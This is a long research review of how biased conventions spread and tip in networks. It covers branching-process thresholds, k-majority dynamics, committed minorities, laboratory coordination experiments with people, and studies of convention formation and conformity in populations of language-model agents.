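Everyone started in −1, and a player who sees even one −1 chooses −1, so the player is in −1 now exactly when at least one branch reaches back to the start. The share of players in −1 therefore equals the probability that a branching process has not died out.

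A branching process of this kind dies out with certainty if each branch has at most one successor on average. Suppose everyone follows d people. Two undistorted looks fall on the same person with probability 1/d, so the average number of successors is

2(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/d.

Writing ρ for 1/d and setting this average equal to 1 gives the critical value

p_c = (√(1 − ρ) − (1 − ρ))/ρ.

If everyone follows six people, p_c is about 0.477. It approaches one half as the lists grow longer and falls to 0.414 if everyone follows only two, the minimum the theorem allows. The shape of the network therefore matters much less here than under the majority rule of Anagnostopoulos and colleagues. Requiring three sightings instead of two has a larger effect. Each undistorted look still starts a branch, so the average number of branches on long lists is 3(1 − p) and the critical value rises to 2/3.

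When players follow different numbers of people, ρ is the average of 1/d over all links, where d is the number of people the followed person follows. People with many followers count more because trails reach them more often. Suppose half of the players have ten followers each and follow two people, and the other half have two followers each and follow ten. Players follow six people on average, but five out of six links lead to someone who follows only two. This raises ρ to 13/30, from 1/6 when everyone follows six, and lowers the critical value to about 0.429. Someone who follows two people has an even chance of looking at the same person twice, in which case one person in +1 provides both sightings.

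Below the critical value, some trails never die out, and part of the population stays in −1. If everyone follows the same number of people, this part is

1 − p²/((1 − p)²(1 − ρ)).

Otherwise a small correction applies. The formulas give the following shares:

| Network | Critical p | Share in −1 when p = 0.3 | Share in −1 when p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows six people and has six followers | 0.477 | 78% | 20% |
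| Half follow two and have ten followers, half the reverse | 0.429 | 69% | close to 0% |

Capannoli and colleagues illustrate the theorem with simulations of 10,000 players on both networks and on a third with the same ρ as the first. A distortion of 45% is enough to bring nearly everyone to the new convention on the unequal network, but not on the other two. The simulation caption assigns some of the values to the wrong networks, so the table follows the formulas. The preprint's abstract also wrongly describes the lasting share as the players who hold the new convention, when the theorem defines it as those who keep the old one. The published abstract (Capannoli and colleagues, 2026) doesn't have this error.

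### The time until the last player switches

The theorem of Capannoli and colleagues concerns the share of players in each state in a very large population, not full consensus. It covers random networks with given numbers of followers, at times that grow with n but more slowly than log n. If p is at least p_c, the share in −1 is close to zero at those times, but 0.1% of a million players is still a thousand players. The preprint's abstract describes a consensus in constant time, which is a stronger claim than the theorem.

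Capannoli and colleagues offer only a conjecture about the time to full consensus. If p is at least p_c, they expect all players to be in +1 after a time proportional to log n. If p is below p_c, they expect some players to remain in −1 for a time that grows exponentially with n. They also expect this time to be memoryless, meaning that the remaining wait does not depend on how long the population has already gone without reaching consensus.

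At exactly p_c, the conjectured time looks too short. If each branch of a branching process has one successor on average, the probability that the process survives for t time units falls only in proportion to 1/t. After a time proportional to log n, many players would probably still be in −1.

*Phase Transitions in Biased Opinion Dynamics with 2-Choices Rule* (Mukhopadhyay, 2024) proves a theorem on full consensus for the rule described earlier, in which players in a well-mixed population either adopt +1 outright or sample two others. When the bias is above a critical value of 1/9, consensus takes on the order of n log n updates.

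### Following the majority of a small sample

The value 1/9 also appears on many networks that are not well mixed. In *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models*, Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues (2020) study players who all revise at once, each following the majority of k randomly sampled neighbours. They compare two kinds of outside influence, a distortion that makes each sampled neighbour appear to be in +1 with probability p, and a push that makes each player adopt +1 outright with probability p, as in the model of Anagnostopoulos and colleagues. The theorem covers any network whose minimum number of neighbours per player grows faster than log n.

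The critical value for samples of three follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share x of the population is in −1 and the influence distorts what players see. Each sampled neighbour appears to be in −1 with probability (1 − p)x, and a player chooses −1 if at least two of the three do. The share stays constant if

x = 3(1 − p)²x² − 2(1 − p)³x³.

One solution is x = 0, where everyone is in +1. Dividing by x leaves a quadratic equation, which has real solutions only if p is at most 1/9. Above 1/9, x = 0 is the only real solution, so the old convention keeps declining. Cruciani and colleagues prove that +1 then gains a majority, and soon nearly the whole population, within a number of rounds that does not depend on n. Below 1/9, a population that starts in −1 keeps a majority there for more rounds than any fixed power of n.

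The critical value of p rises with the sample size. The table lists this value and the share of players still in −1 when p is just below it. The entries for samples of five and seven are numerical solutions of the corresponding equations.

| Neighbours sampled | Critical p | Share in −1 with distorted sight | Share in −1 with pushed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (voter rule) | none | none | none |
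| 3 | 11.1% | 84% | 75% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 87% | 72% |
| 7 | 19.9% | 88% | 71% |
| All neighbours | 50% | nearly 100% | about 50% |

Both kinds of influence have the same critical value because the share that appears to be in −1 under distortion changes in the same way as the share that really is in −1 under a push. Below the critical value, the old convention's true share is 1/(1 − p) times as large under distortion as under a push, because distortion makes the convention seem less popular than it is.

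If players break ties at random, a sample of an even size produces the same behaviour as a sample with one fewer neighbour. Cruciani and colleagues prove that sampling four neighbours is equivalent to sampling three, and sampling two is equivalent to copying one. A model in which players sample two neighbours and break ties at random would therefore have no critical value. The model of Capannoli and colleagues has a critical value near one half because its players settle every disagreement in favour of −1.

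### Sudden and gradual change

The two-sighting rule and the majority of three also behave differently near the critical value. Under the two-sighting rule, the share of players in −1 shrinks smoothly to zero as p approaches p_c, so the new convention grows steadily as the influence gets stronger. With samples of three and pushed choices, the share in +1 jumps from only 25% of players just below the critical value to nearly all of them just above it, so a small increase in the push can shift most players with little warning.

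If players sample three neighbours, everyone starts at −1, and the push towards +1 affects 5% of choices, about 6% of the population ends up at +1. But if a temporary campaign first moves more than about 44% of players, chosen at random, to +1, the same 5% push then moves nearly everyone else to +1.

Under the two-sighting rule, no such campaign works for long if p is below its critical value. Suppose everyone follows six people, p is 0.3, and a campaign leaves only 1% of players, chosen at random, in −1. A trail that survives long has many branches, and at least one of them almost certainly leads to a player who started in −1. The share in −1 therefore climbs back to about 78%. A single look at the old convention is enough to bring it back under this rule, whereas under a majority rule it returns only if it is still common.

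Cruciani and colleagues also apply their theorem to two communities in opposite states, where each player has the same share z of its links to the other community. These links act like a distortion of strength z, because a sampled neighbour is in the opposing state with that probability. If z is below the critical value, both communities are likely to keep their conventions for longer than any fixed power of n. When players sample three neighbours, fewer than one-ninth of the links can cross between communities for this to hold. When players follow the majority of all their neighbours, almost half can cross, which is consistent with the condition for cohesive groups.

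### How the form of the bias changes the outcome

A "bias of 40%" can mean at least three things: a higher payoff from +1, a 40% chance of adopting +1 outright, or a 40% chance of mistaking a neighbour in −1 for one in +1. The table compares these biases on a large, dense network where all players start in −1, have no other bias, revise simultaneously and follow the majority of all their neighbours. The strength of the payoff bias is its size divided by the player's total weight.

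| What the bias acts on | Strength 0.4 | Strength 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | everyone stays in −1 | everyone stays in −1 |
| Choices | about 40% in +1 for a very long time | everyone in +1 after two rounds |
| What players see | nobody in +1 for a very long time | everyone in +1 after one round |

The payoff bias has no effect in either column because it makes nobody stubborn. Rare mistakes could still start a cascade, but unlike a one-sided push, they would also allow the population to leave the favoured consensus.

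A push on players' choices constantly produces early adopters, even when it is too weak to tip the population. A distortion of what players see produces hardly any, because each player looks at many neighbours and the errors average out. At a strength of 0.4, a player with 1,000 neighbours in −1 sees about 400 of them in +1 and almost never sees 500. Someone surveying the players' choices would detect the push immediately but might miss the distortion, although both tip the population at the same strength.

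These models also choose at random, at each revision, whether a player is pushed. If the same players were pushed every time, they would be stubborn players, and the critical value could change. The critical value stays at 1/9 (11.1%) when players in a well-mixed population follow the majority of three others. When players sample two others and count their own state as the third, it is still 11.1% for a random push, but it rises to the 17.2% found earlier for permanent stubborn players. The random push has a lower threshold because a player it has just moved to +1 counts that new state at the next revision, which helps to keep the player there. Counting its own state makes no difference to a stubborn player, which would never have switched anyway.

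Real platforms may both favour one opinion and reduce people's contact with opposing ones. *Opinion formation on social networks with algorithmic bias* models a content filter that does both. A strong enough imbalance can determine the final opinion, but coexistence and polarisation are also possible. The model includes people who sometimes act independently of others, so the favoured opinion may not win completely.

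Stubborn opponents also remove the guarantee of consensus on the favoured state. *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics* (Fotouhi and Rabbat, 2012) studies players influenced by their neighbours, the population as a whole and mass media that favour +1. It uses an approximation that treats all players with the same number of neighbours alike. Consensus on +1 is inevitable without opponents, but with enough stubborn opponents the effect of the media disappears and the average state ends up on the opponents' side.

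Suppose that, in a well-mixed population under the voter rule, flexible players adopt +1 with probability α and otherwise copy a random player. The population stays near an even split if a share α/(1 + α) of all players always plays −1. Stubborn opponents therefore balance a bias of α = 25% if they make up 20% of the population, and a bias of 1% if they make up about 1%.

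## Experiments with people who prefer different conventions

Most of the results above depend on an assumed rule for how players revise their states. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the network and the payments, and participants revise however they like. Several experiments pay people for matching others, but pay each person more for matching on one option than on the other. The original papers label the two options with colours or the words "up" and "down", and this report labels them +1 and −1. Someone who earns more by matching on +1 has a bias towards +1.

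### One minute to agree

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) had 36 students play 81 games in one session. Each student controlled one position in a network of about 101 links, so players had between five and six neighbours on average. Players could change state at any time. They saw their neighbours' current states and a bar showing the share of links that joined players in the same state. Everyone earned money if all 36 players were in the same state at any moment within one minute. Otherwise nobody did.

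A player with a weak preference earned $1.25 if the group agreed on the player's preferred state and $0.75 if it agreed on the other. For a strong preference, the amounts were $1.50 and $0.50. The software randomly assigned people to positions for each game. It also varied which colour each person saw for a given state, so the group could not settle on red for the whole session.

In 54 games, half of the players preferred +1 and half preferred −1. Some of these games used networks with random links, and others used networks with hubs (a few players with many neighbours). The number of links within the two sides was twice, equal to or half the number between them. In the other 27 games, all on networks with hubs, the 6, 9 or 14 players with the most neighbours preferred +1 and everyone else preferred −1.

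The players agreed in 55 of the 81 games, or 68%, and took 44 seconds on average when they did.

| Games | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Two equal sides, random links | 11 of 27 |
| Two equal sides, network with hubs | 20 of 27 |
| Well-connected minority, network with hubs | 24 of 27 |
| Two equal sides, most links between the sides | 14 of 18 |
| Two equal sides, other arrangements of links | 17 of 36 |
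| Both sides with weak preferences | 19 of 27 |
| Both sides with strong preferences | 14 of 27 |
| One side strong, the other weak | 22 of 27 |

According to Kearns and colleagues, networks with many links between the sides succeed because players are more aware of opposing preferences. Morris's cohesive groups offer a simpler explanation. If two-thirds of a player's neighbours share its preference and start in the state they prefer, the player has little reason to leave it. If only one-third do, most players see the other state around them from the start, and many switch.

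When one side had strong preferences and the other had weak ones, the side with strong preferences won 18 of the 22 games that ended in agreement. Kearns and colleagues conclude that having "extremists" in a fairly indifferent population helps it reach agreement. But the evidence for this is thin, because these games produced only three more agreements than games with weak preferences on both sides. All 81 games involved the same 36 people, so they are not independent tests.

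### A minority with many neighbours

Groups with a well-connected minority reached agreement in 24 of 27 games, always on the minority's preferred state. There were nine games for each minority size, so even the minority of six, outnumbered five to one, won at least six of its nine games. Unlike stubborn players, the minority players were free to give way.

In a typical game, most players first chose −1, which the majority preferred, and the population then shifted towards +1. With a minority of six, the population usually moved away from +1 during the first 20 seconds.

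A simple rule that Kearns and colleagues tested in simulations helps to explain the reversal. A player chooses each state with a probability proportional to the payment for agreeing on that state multiplied by the share of neighbours currently in it. A player is more likely than not to choose its less preferred state once more than 62.5% of its neighbours are in that state if its preference is weak, or more than 75% if its preference is strong. For example, if a player who prefers −1 has three neighbours and two of them are hubs in +1, the player is more likely than not to choose +1 if its preference is weak, but not if it is strong. If all three neighbours are in +1, the player chooses +1 whatever the payments, so no player is stubborn under this rule.

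In simulations on the same networks, the time this rule took to produce agreement had a correlation of 0.60 with the time people took. This suggests that a noisy threshold rule predicts which networks make agreement hard, but the comparison doesn't test whether individuals follow the rule.

### What holding out earned

Kearns and colleagues measured a player's stubbornness as the time the player spent in their preferred state while most of their neighbours were in the other state. More stubborn players earned more over the session. The correlation was 0.43, or 0.55 when stubbornness was measured in the first nine seconds. Players who changed state often in the opening seconds earned less.

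These correlations do not prove that holding out raises earnings. Total earnings ranged from $46.50 to $58.75, no more than random assignment of positions would be expected to produce. Luck could also explain part of the link, because a member of the well-connected minority starts out surrounded by players in the other state and usually wins. But people differed in stubbornness more than random assignment can explain, so some of the variation was due to personal style.

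No player held out regardless of what the others did. The highest earner accepted their less preferred state in 27 of the 55 agreements, and everyone else did so more often, up to 40 times. Only five games failed because someone opposed all of their neighbours for more than the last two seconds. Three people caused these failures, and one of them, whose earnings were fairly low, caused three of the five.

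In a survey afterwards, students described behaviour that the threshold rule does not include. Of the 36 students, 24 said they began with the state that paid them more. Signalling was mentioned by 27, either their own or that of others, though many found it annoying and unhelpful. The same number said they followed neighbours with many links or held out longer when they had many links themselves.

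### The effect of paying only for unanimity

Participants earned nothing if the network split, so they had a reason to consider more than their neighbours' choices. If they had been paid for each neighbour who matched them, two cohesive groups could each have been content with a different convention. The scheme used here makes agreement more likely than payment per neighbour would, so the 68% success rate should not be read as the rate for ordinary conventions.

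The usual definition of equilibrium also rules out few outcomes in these games. If at least two players are in each state, nobody can bring about unanimity by changing state alone, so nobody gains by doing so. Nearly every split is therefore an equilibrium, whatever the network. The network mattered because neighbours' states were almost the only evidence players had of where the whole group was heading.

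In a simplified case, giving way would secure agreement on the other state, while holding out would either win everyone over or leave the group unpaid. A player with a weak preference should then earn more on average by holding out if the chance of success is above 0.75/1.25, or 60%. For a player with a strong preference, the threshold is only 33%. Two sides with strong preferences can therefore both have reason to hold out, which fits their lower success rate.

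Later games support this explanation. In Kearns, Judd and Vorobeychik's *Behavioral Experiments on a Network Formation Game* (2012), players again had one minute to reach unanimity, but they started without links and could buy them. In the first session, groups agreed in 19 of 30 games when the preferred state paid twice as much as the other. The paper gives this rate as 53%, although 19 of 30 is 63%.

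 When it paid four times as much, they agreed in only 4 of 24.

### Payment for each matching neighbour

In *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2019) used payments much closer to the threshold model. They ran 12 sessions in Madrid and Utrecht with 20 people each, of whom ten preferred one state and ten preferred the other. Players earned 10 points for each neighbour they matched on their preferred state, 8 for each they matched on the other state, and nothing for a mismatch. Each group played 20 rounds on each of three fixed networks, and after every round players learned how many of their neighbours had chosen each state.

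With these payments, a player following the threshold rule chooses its preferred state when more than 4/9 of its neighbours are in it. For a player with fewer than nine neighbours, this bias only breaks ties, so it has an effect only when the number of neighbours is even.

| Network | Outcome in the last five rounds | Choices a simulation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A few hubs | nearly full agreement | 96% |
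| Clustered | settled, usually with both states present | 76% |
| Random | six of twelve groups had not settled | 59% |

In the simulation, players start in their preferred state and then become more likely to choose the state that would have paid best in the previous round. This behavior resembles the threshold rule with some inertia. The outcomes also match the simulations in *Network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (2017), where random networks mostly reached agreement and clustered ones split more often. On the network with hubs, ten of the twelve groups agreed on the state the simulation predicted, and the other two agreed on the opposite state.

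In the combined data, people with an even number of neighbours chose their preferred state more often, as the threshold rule implies. People with more neighbours also chose their preferred state more often. A lower threshold can't explain this, since everyone needed the same share of 4/9. Well-connected players probably chose their preferred state more often because they influenced many people who had few other neighbours. Neither effect appeared reliably on all three networks when Broere and colleagues analysed them separately.

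The researchers expect that the unsettled random networks would have reached agreement with more rounds, but the experiment ran for only 20, too few to confirm this. It also used only one network of each type, so other features of those particular networks may have contributed to the clear contrast between the network with hubs and the clustered one.

### Choosing partners

People can often choose whom they deal with. To test how much this matters, Goyal, Hernández and colleagues (*Integration and Diversity*, 2019) formed groups of 15 in which eight people preferred +1 and seven preferred −1. In some groups, everyone was linked to everyone else. In others, players proposed links at the start of each round, and a link formed if both sides proposed it. Players then saw the network and chose a state. Each group played 20 rounds.

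Players who chose their preferred state earned 4 points, plus 4 for each neighbour who chose the same state. Players who chose the other state earned 2 points, plus 2 for each neighbour who also chose it. On the complete network, if everyone chose +1, the majority's preferred state, each majority member would earn 60 points and each minority member 30. If everyone chose their own preference, majority members would earn 32 each and minority members 28.

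| Links between players | Agreed on +1 | Agreed on −1 | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network, fixed | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chosen, free | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chosen, at a cost of 0.5 points each | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chosen, with a subsidy of 0.3 points each | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chosen, with a subsidy of 0.1 points each | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Nearly complete network, fixed | 4 | 1 | 7 |

When links were free, players formed about 95 of the 105 possible links but still split every time. When links cost 0.5 points, the two sides cut nearly all ties with each other. *Integration and diversity* (2021), the published version, states in its abstract that people who choose their links always split, whatever the cost, but the 2019 appendix reports three groups that agreed under the smaller subsidy.

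On a complete network, the threshold rule allows the minority either to stay in −1 or to end up in +1. A minority member does best in −1 if at least five others are in −1, and in +1 otherwise. If all seven minority members start in −1, each sees six others there and stays. But if three of them start in +1, each of the remaining four sees only three others in −1 and wants to switch, while the three already in +1 have no reason to leave.

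On the fixed complete network, about 40% of the minority, or nearly three people out of seven, chose +1 at the start. When players chose their links, only about 10% did. The threshold rule can explain how each group continued from its first choices, but not why those choices differed.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that people used links as signals, and that a minority member who did not link to some of the majority showed an intention to stay with −1. To separate signalling from the effect of the network's shape, they imposed networks like those players had built, with seven of the 56 links between the sides missing. Seven of the 12 groups on these networks split, compared with one of six on the complete network and all six groups whose members chose their own links. The missing links may therefore matter as well as the act of choosing, though there were few groups.

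Letting players choose their links reduced the majority's earnings far more than the minority's. Minority members earned about the same on average either way, because groups on the complete network took longer to settle.

### When a small minority gives way

In *Conflict and segregation in networks* (Ellwardt, Hernández and colleagues, 2014), participants chose both their links and one of two states. In each group of 15, either everyone preferred the same state or a minority of three or seven preferred the other. Participants earned 6 points for matching a neighbour on their preferred state and 4 on the other, and lost 2 points for each link they proposed. They chose their preferred state 99.3% of the time, and hardly any links joined people with different preferences.

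Members of a minority of three earn 14 points each if they are linked only to each other, but would earn 32 each in a complete network where everyone chose the majority's state. No minority member could move to that network alone, because the majority proposed almost no links to them. The network divided when people chose their partners. After that, choosing the preferred state was the best response, so these results are consistent with the threshold rule.

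Goyal and colleagues found the opposite outcome with the same group sizes and the same values for matching. 78% of the minority chose the majority's state in the first round, and all of them did by the third. The minority kept proposing links to the majority, which eventually accepted.

One likely reason is that Goyal and colleagues kept the same people together for all 20 rounds, while Ellwardt and colleagues reshuffled the groups every round. A minority member who conformed could earn the majority's trust only in a lasting group. Ellwardt and colleagues, unlike Goyal and colleagues, also charged people for proposals that nobody accepted. The two experiments cannot separate these explanations.

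### Building a network for unanimity

Payments for unanimity give people a reason to link to opponents, but letting players choose their links did not help groups agree in the games run by Kearns, Judd and Vorobeychik. Players could buy a link without the other person's consent, and afterwards both saw each other's state. Across the first two sessions, groups agreed in 44% of 171 games, compared with 68% in the earlier experiment on fixed networks.

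To find out whether people had run out of time, the researchers gave 18 of the finished networks to new participants, who could not buy links. These groups did only slightly better, so the networks themselves made the task hard. Most connections ran through a few central players, and removing one or two of them often split the network. Many people bought few links or none and left others to pay.

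The chance to add links also weakened the well-connected minority. On networks that started with the same hubs and preferences as in 2009, groups agreed in 22 of 36 games, and the majority's state won about a third of those, after winning none before. The researchers suggest that extra links let members of the majority discover how many others shared their preference. A minority's power may therefore depend on others seeing only a small part of the population.

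### Deviations from the best response

People usually follow the threshold rule when their payments depend on their neighbours' choices. *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (2016) found that 96% of decisions in a network experiment were best responses to others' current choices. Players deviated less often when deviating cost them more, as log-linear learning assumes.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, studied a large population with two groups that preferred different states. Participants mostly chose best responses. How often they deviated depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from the deviation, whereas in log-linear learning only the difference between the two matters. The two groups also deviated in different ways, and deviations became smaller over time.

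These details affect long-run predictions. In Goyal and colleagues' complete network, the theory of rare mistakes predicts agreement on +1. Two mistakes by minority members can end the split, while leaving either consensus takes five. The theory also predicts agreement on +1 when links are free, yet all six groups split. The experiment lasted only 20 rounds, so mistakes might eventually have ended those splits. But if people make fewer mistakes with experience, a split that survives the early rounds may last much longer than a theory with a constant error rate predicts.

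## Experiments with planted committed minorities

In the experiments described so far, every participant was free to change their choice. Other researchers plant players who never leave one convention, or change the payments once a group has settled on a convention, to see whether the rest of the group switches. Papers call the planted players "committed", meaning stubborn. In this section, −1 is the established convention and +1 is the alternative.

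### The naming game

Most of these experiments are versions of the naming game, in which players meet in pairs and try to agree on a name for something. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analyses a version with two names, +1 and −1. A player can know either name or both. At each step, a random speaker says a name it knows to a random listener, choosing at random if it knows both. If the listener already knows that name, both players forget the other name. If not, the listener learns it. Stubborn players always say +1 and never learn −1.

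Suppose a share a of a large, well-mixed population is stubborn and everyone else starts out knowing only −1. The old name can survive only if the equation

z³ − (2 − a/2)z + 1 + a/2 = 0

has a solution z between 0 and 1, in which case a share z² of the population still knows only −1. The largest a that allows this is about 9.8%, which is the critical mass. Just below it, about 65% of players still know only the old name, and the time until everyone adopts the new one grows exponentially with the size of the population. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm of the size.

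This critical mass is well below the 17.2% found earlier for players who switch after sampling two others in the opposite state. One reason is that a player in the naming game who has learned +1 can pass it on before giving up −1. If players who know both names stayed silent, the critical mass would be 13.4%. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) gives a critical mass of about 7% for a variant in which only the listener changes its memory.

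### A tipping point among people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested for a critical mass among people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired group members at random and showed everyone the same picture of a face. Both members of a pair typed a name for the face, and each gained $0.10 if the names matched or lost $0.10 if they did not. Participants saw only their partner's answer, and did not know how large the group was or that some members were working for the researchers.

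Once nearly everyone in a group was using the same name, the planted players all switched to a different one and used it until the end. In five groups, the planted players made up at most 21% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the planted players made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single additional planted player was enough for the new name to take over.

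Centola and colleagues had predicted the tipping point with a simple memory model in which players use the name they have heard most often in their last M interactions as listeners. With M = 12, this rule correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices, and simulated populations of 1,000 tipped when the committed minority reached 24.2%.

A balance equation like those for well-mixed populations gives the same value. Let p be the share of +1 among all the names that players say, and f(p) the probability that +1 is the most common of twelve remembered names, with ties broken at random. The shares stay constant when

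p = a + (1 − a) f(p).

If a is above 24.2%, the only solution is p = 1, where everyone says +1.

The experiment is good evidence that a tipping point exists, but not of exactly where it lies. No group had a planted share between 21% and 25%, and the groups played for about 45 rounds on average. In simulations of that length, minorities of 25% to 30% do not always win everyone over, though they would with more time. Participants also had no reason to prefer the old name except that others used it.

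### When the old convention becomes costly

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) gave participants a growing reason to abandon an established convention, but did not plant a committed minority. The growing reason to switch makes their experiment the closest test of a persistent bias. It involved 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members.

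In every period, the participants met in random pairs and chose between two colours, −1 and +1. At first, everyone earned more by choosing −1, and every group settled on it. Then the payments changed for one person after another, until everyone earned more by choosing +1. All participants knew how this worked. When the two people in a pair chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of group members who chose the opposite colour to theirs, so the first people to try +1 paid the most.

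Let b be the extra reward for choosing +1 and c the largest penalty. Choosing +1 pays immediately once the share of others choosing it exceeds

1/2 − b/(2c).

This is the threshold from the beginning of this report, where b is the bias and c is the total weight. In the main version, b was 14% of c, which gives a threshold of 43%. A larger reward lowered the threshold to 30% in another version, and a smaller penalty lowered it to 23% in a third.

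Under the threshold rule, nobody would leave −1 first in any of these versions, since b is always smaller than c. But people may also consider how their own choice affects what others do later. Andreoni and colleagues therefore assume that each person expects their own move to bring the change forward by some number of periods, γ. That person's threshold is then

1/2 − (1 + γ)b/(2c),

and a person for whom it is zero or less is willing to go first. In the 43% version, this takes a γ of about 6, and in the 30% version only 1.5. Andreoni and colleagues estimate that γ averages 1.7 with a standard deviation of 1.9. If γ follows a normal distribution, as they assume, about 1% of people would go first in the 43% version and about 55% in the 30% version.

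The groups behaved accordingly:

| Version | Threshold | Groups that changed to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for +1 | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for the earliest to change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
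| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the main version, all six groups kept a convention that nobody preferred any longer. But every group switched when the bias was 40% of the total weight, so people who look ahead can abandon a bad convention even if the bias makes nobody stubborn.

When participants could set the penalty, they raised it over time, which did not help them. They apparently wanted to avoid the losses of a transition, and were especially likely to raise the penalty after paying a large one themselves.

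Of the policies that left the payments for each choice unchanged, the poll worked best. It took place in the fourteenth period, when most people were likely to prefer +1. Everyone already knew that preferences were shifting, so the poll probably worked mainly by making people expect others to switch. Telling participants beforehand what most people in other groups had preferred in each period had a similar effect. With only six groups per version, the difference between three changes and none could be due to chance.

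Faster feedback reduced the number of attempts to start a change, probably because it quickly showed the first movers that most others were staying with −1. The prize went to the four people who had chosen the winning colour for longest, which encouraged people to go first but did not encourage others to follow. Participants who tolerated risk and disliked conforming were more likely to go first. Most people who went first would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing −1, even in groups that changed.

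### Language-model agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports a naming game played by agents controlled by large language models. In most runs, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs and picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt contained the results of its last five rounds and described a game with one other player, without mentioning a population. All four models tested still reached a common convention.

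Some letters won far more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. In one test with the letters Q and M, a copy of the model Llama 3.1 with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically no different from an even split. After its first round, it nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, a rule that treats both letters alike.

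The difference appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had played M and then Q, and had met the other letter each time, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, also mismatching both times, chose Q next only 45% of the time. Across the likely histories, agents in their third round chose M 56% of the time. Matches were then more often on M, and agents repeated what had worked. All 40 populations agreed on M. The bias therefore comes from how the model responds to conflicting experience, so testing a single agent without any history cannot detect it.

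The researchers then started populations in agreement on one letter and added stubborn agents who always played the other. The table gives the smallest number of these agents that overturned each convention.

| Model | Agents | Populations that chose M without stubborn agents | Needed to overturn Q | Needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 40 of 40 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 40 of 40 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
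| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 26 of 40 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 36 of 40 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any stubborn agents, so their agreement on Q was not stable. The differences between models are rough estimates, because each figure comes from at most ten runs and the Llama 3 agents had a memory of three rounds instead of five.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed both results on a larger scale. The study recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations. It tested four models and eleven pairs of words. Interaction could strengthen a single agent's preference, create one or reverse it. Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose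 between "African" and "White", "African" won 63% of the time in the smallest populations shown and always in the largest.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) added stubborn agents to simulated populations of 10,000 with the same recorded probabilities. In well-mixed populations, the word that usually won was harder to overturn than its rival in 34 of 44 cases, with four ties.

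### Do the agents already know the game?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argue that these results may come from the models' training data. Language models recognise the set-up as a coordination game and have learned that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. Barrie and Törnberg also consider agreement trivial if agents keep the last name that matched.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several language models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and every answer was one player. An agent that always kept its first successful name would make wider agreement harder, because different pairs start with different names. Stubborn minorities could not overturn a convention if the agents were following a fixed script.

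The reply is convincing on how whole populations behave, since a model would not have learned from its training data that M should beat Q. But the agents may still have learned how to respond to a partner from texts about such games. This possibility matters a great deal for conclusions about people, though little for predicting populations of these agents. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent assessments that language-model agents behave inconsistently in social simulations. Contrary to the reply, the critical-mass results range too widely, from 0% to 67%, to count as a match with the tipping point near 25% in human experiments.

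### Conformity without rewards

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) showed one agent at a time the opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents earned no points for agreeing. Across nine language models and a hundred pairs of opinions, nearly all the responses fitted log-linear learning, the noisy threshold rule described earlier, which theorists had used for decades. Here the rule's sum S is m + h, where m is the average state of the population and h is the model's bias. As before, β measures how closely agents follow the sum.

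A population can stay on the opinion its members do not favour if the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This requires β to be above 1. The limit is about 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.61 for β = 5, and it approaches 1, the limit for stubbornness, as β grows. For Gemini, about 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit, and for ChatGPT about 30%.

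Temporary stubborn agents can have lasting effects. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a population of 50 agents running the model Gemma 3, on a question about gender self-identification. The population moved to the opinion it had not favoured and stayed there after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the model's bias was too strong for the opposite opinion to survive without them. The rule predicted the tipping points well across models and topics.

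### Why the critical mass differs between settings

| Setting | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| Naming game in theory, well mixed | 9.8% |
| The same, but only listeners change their memory | about 7% |
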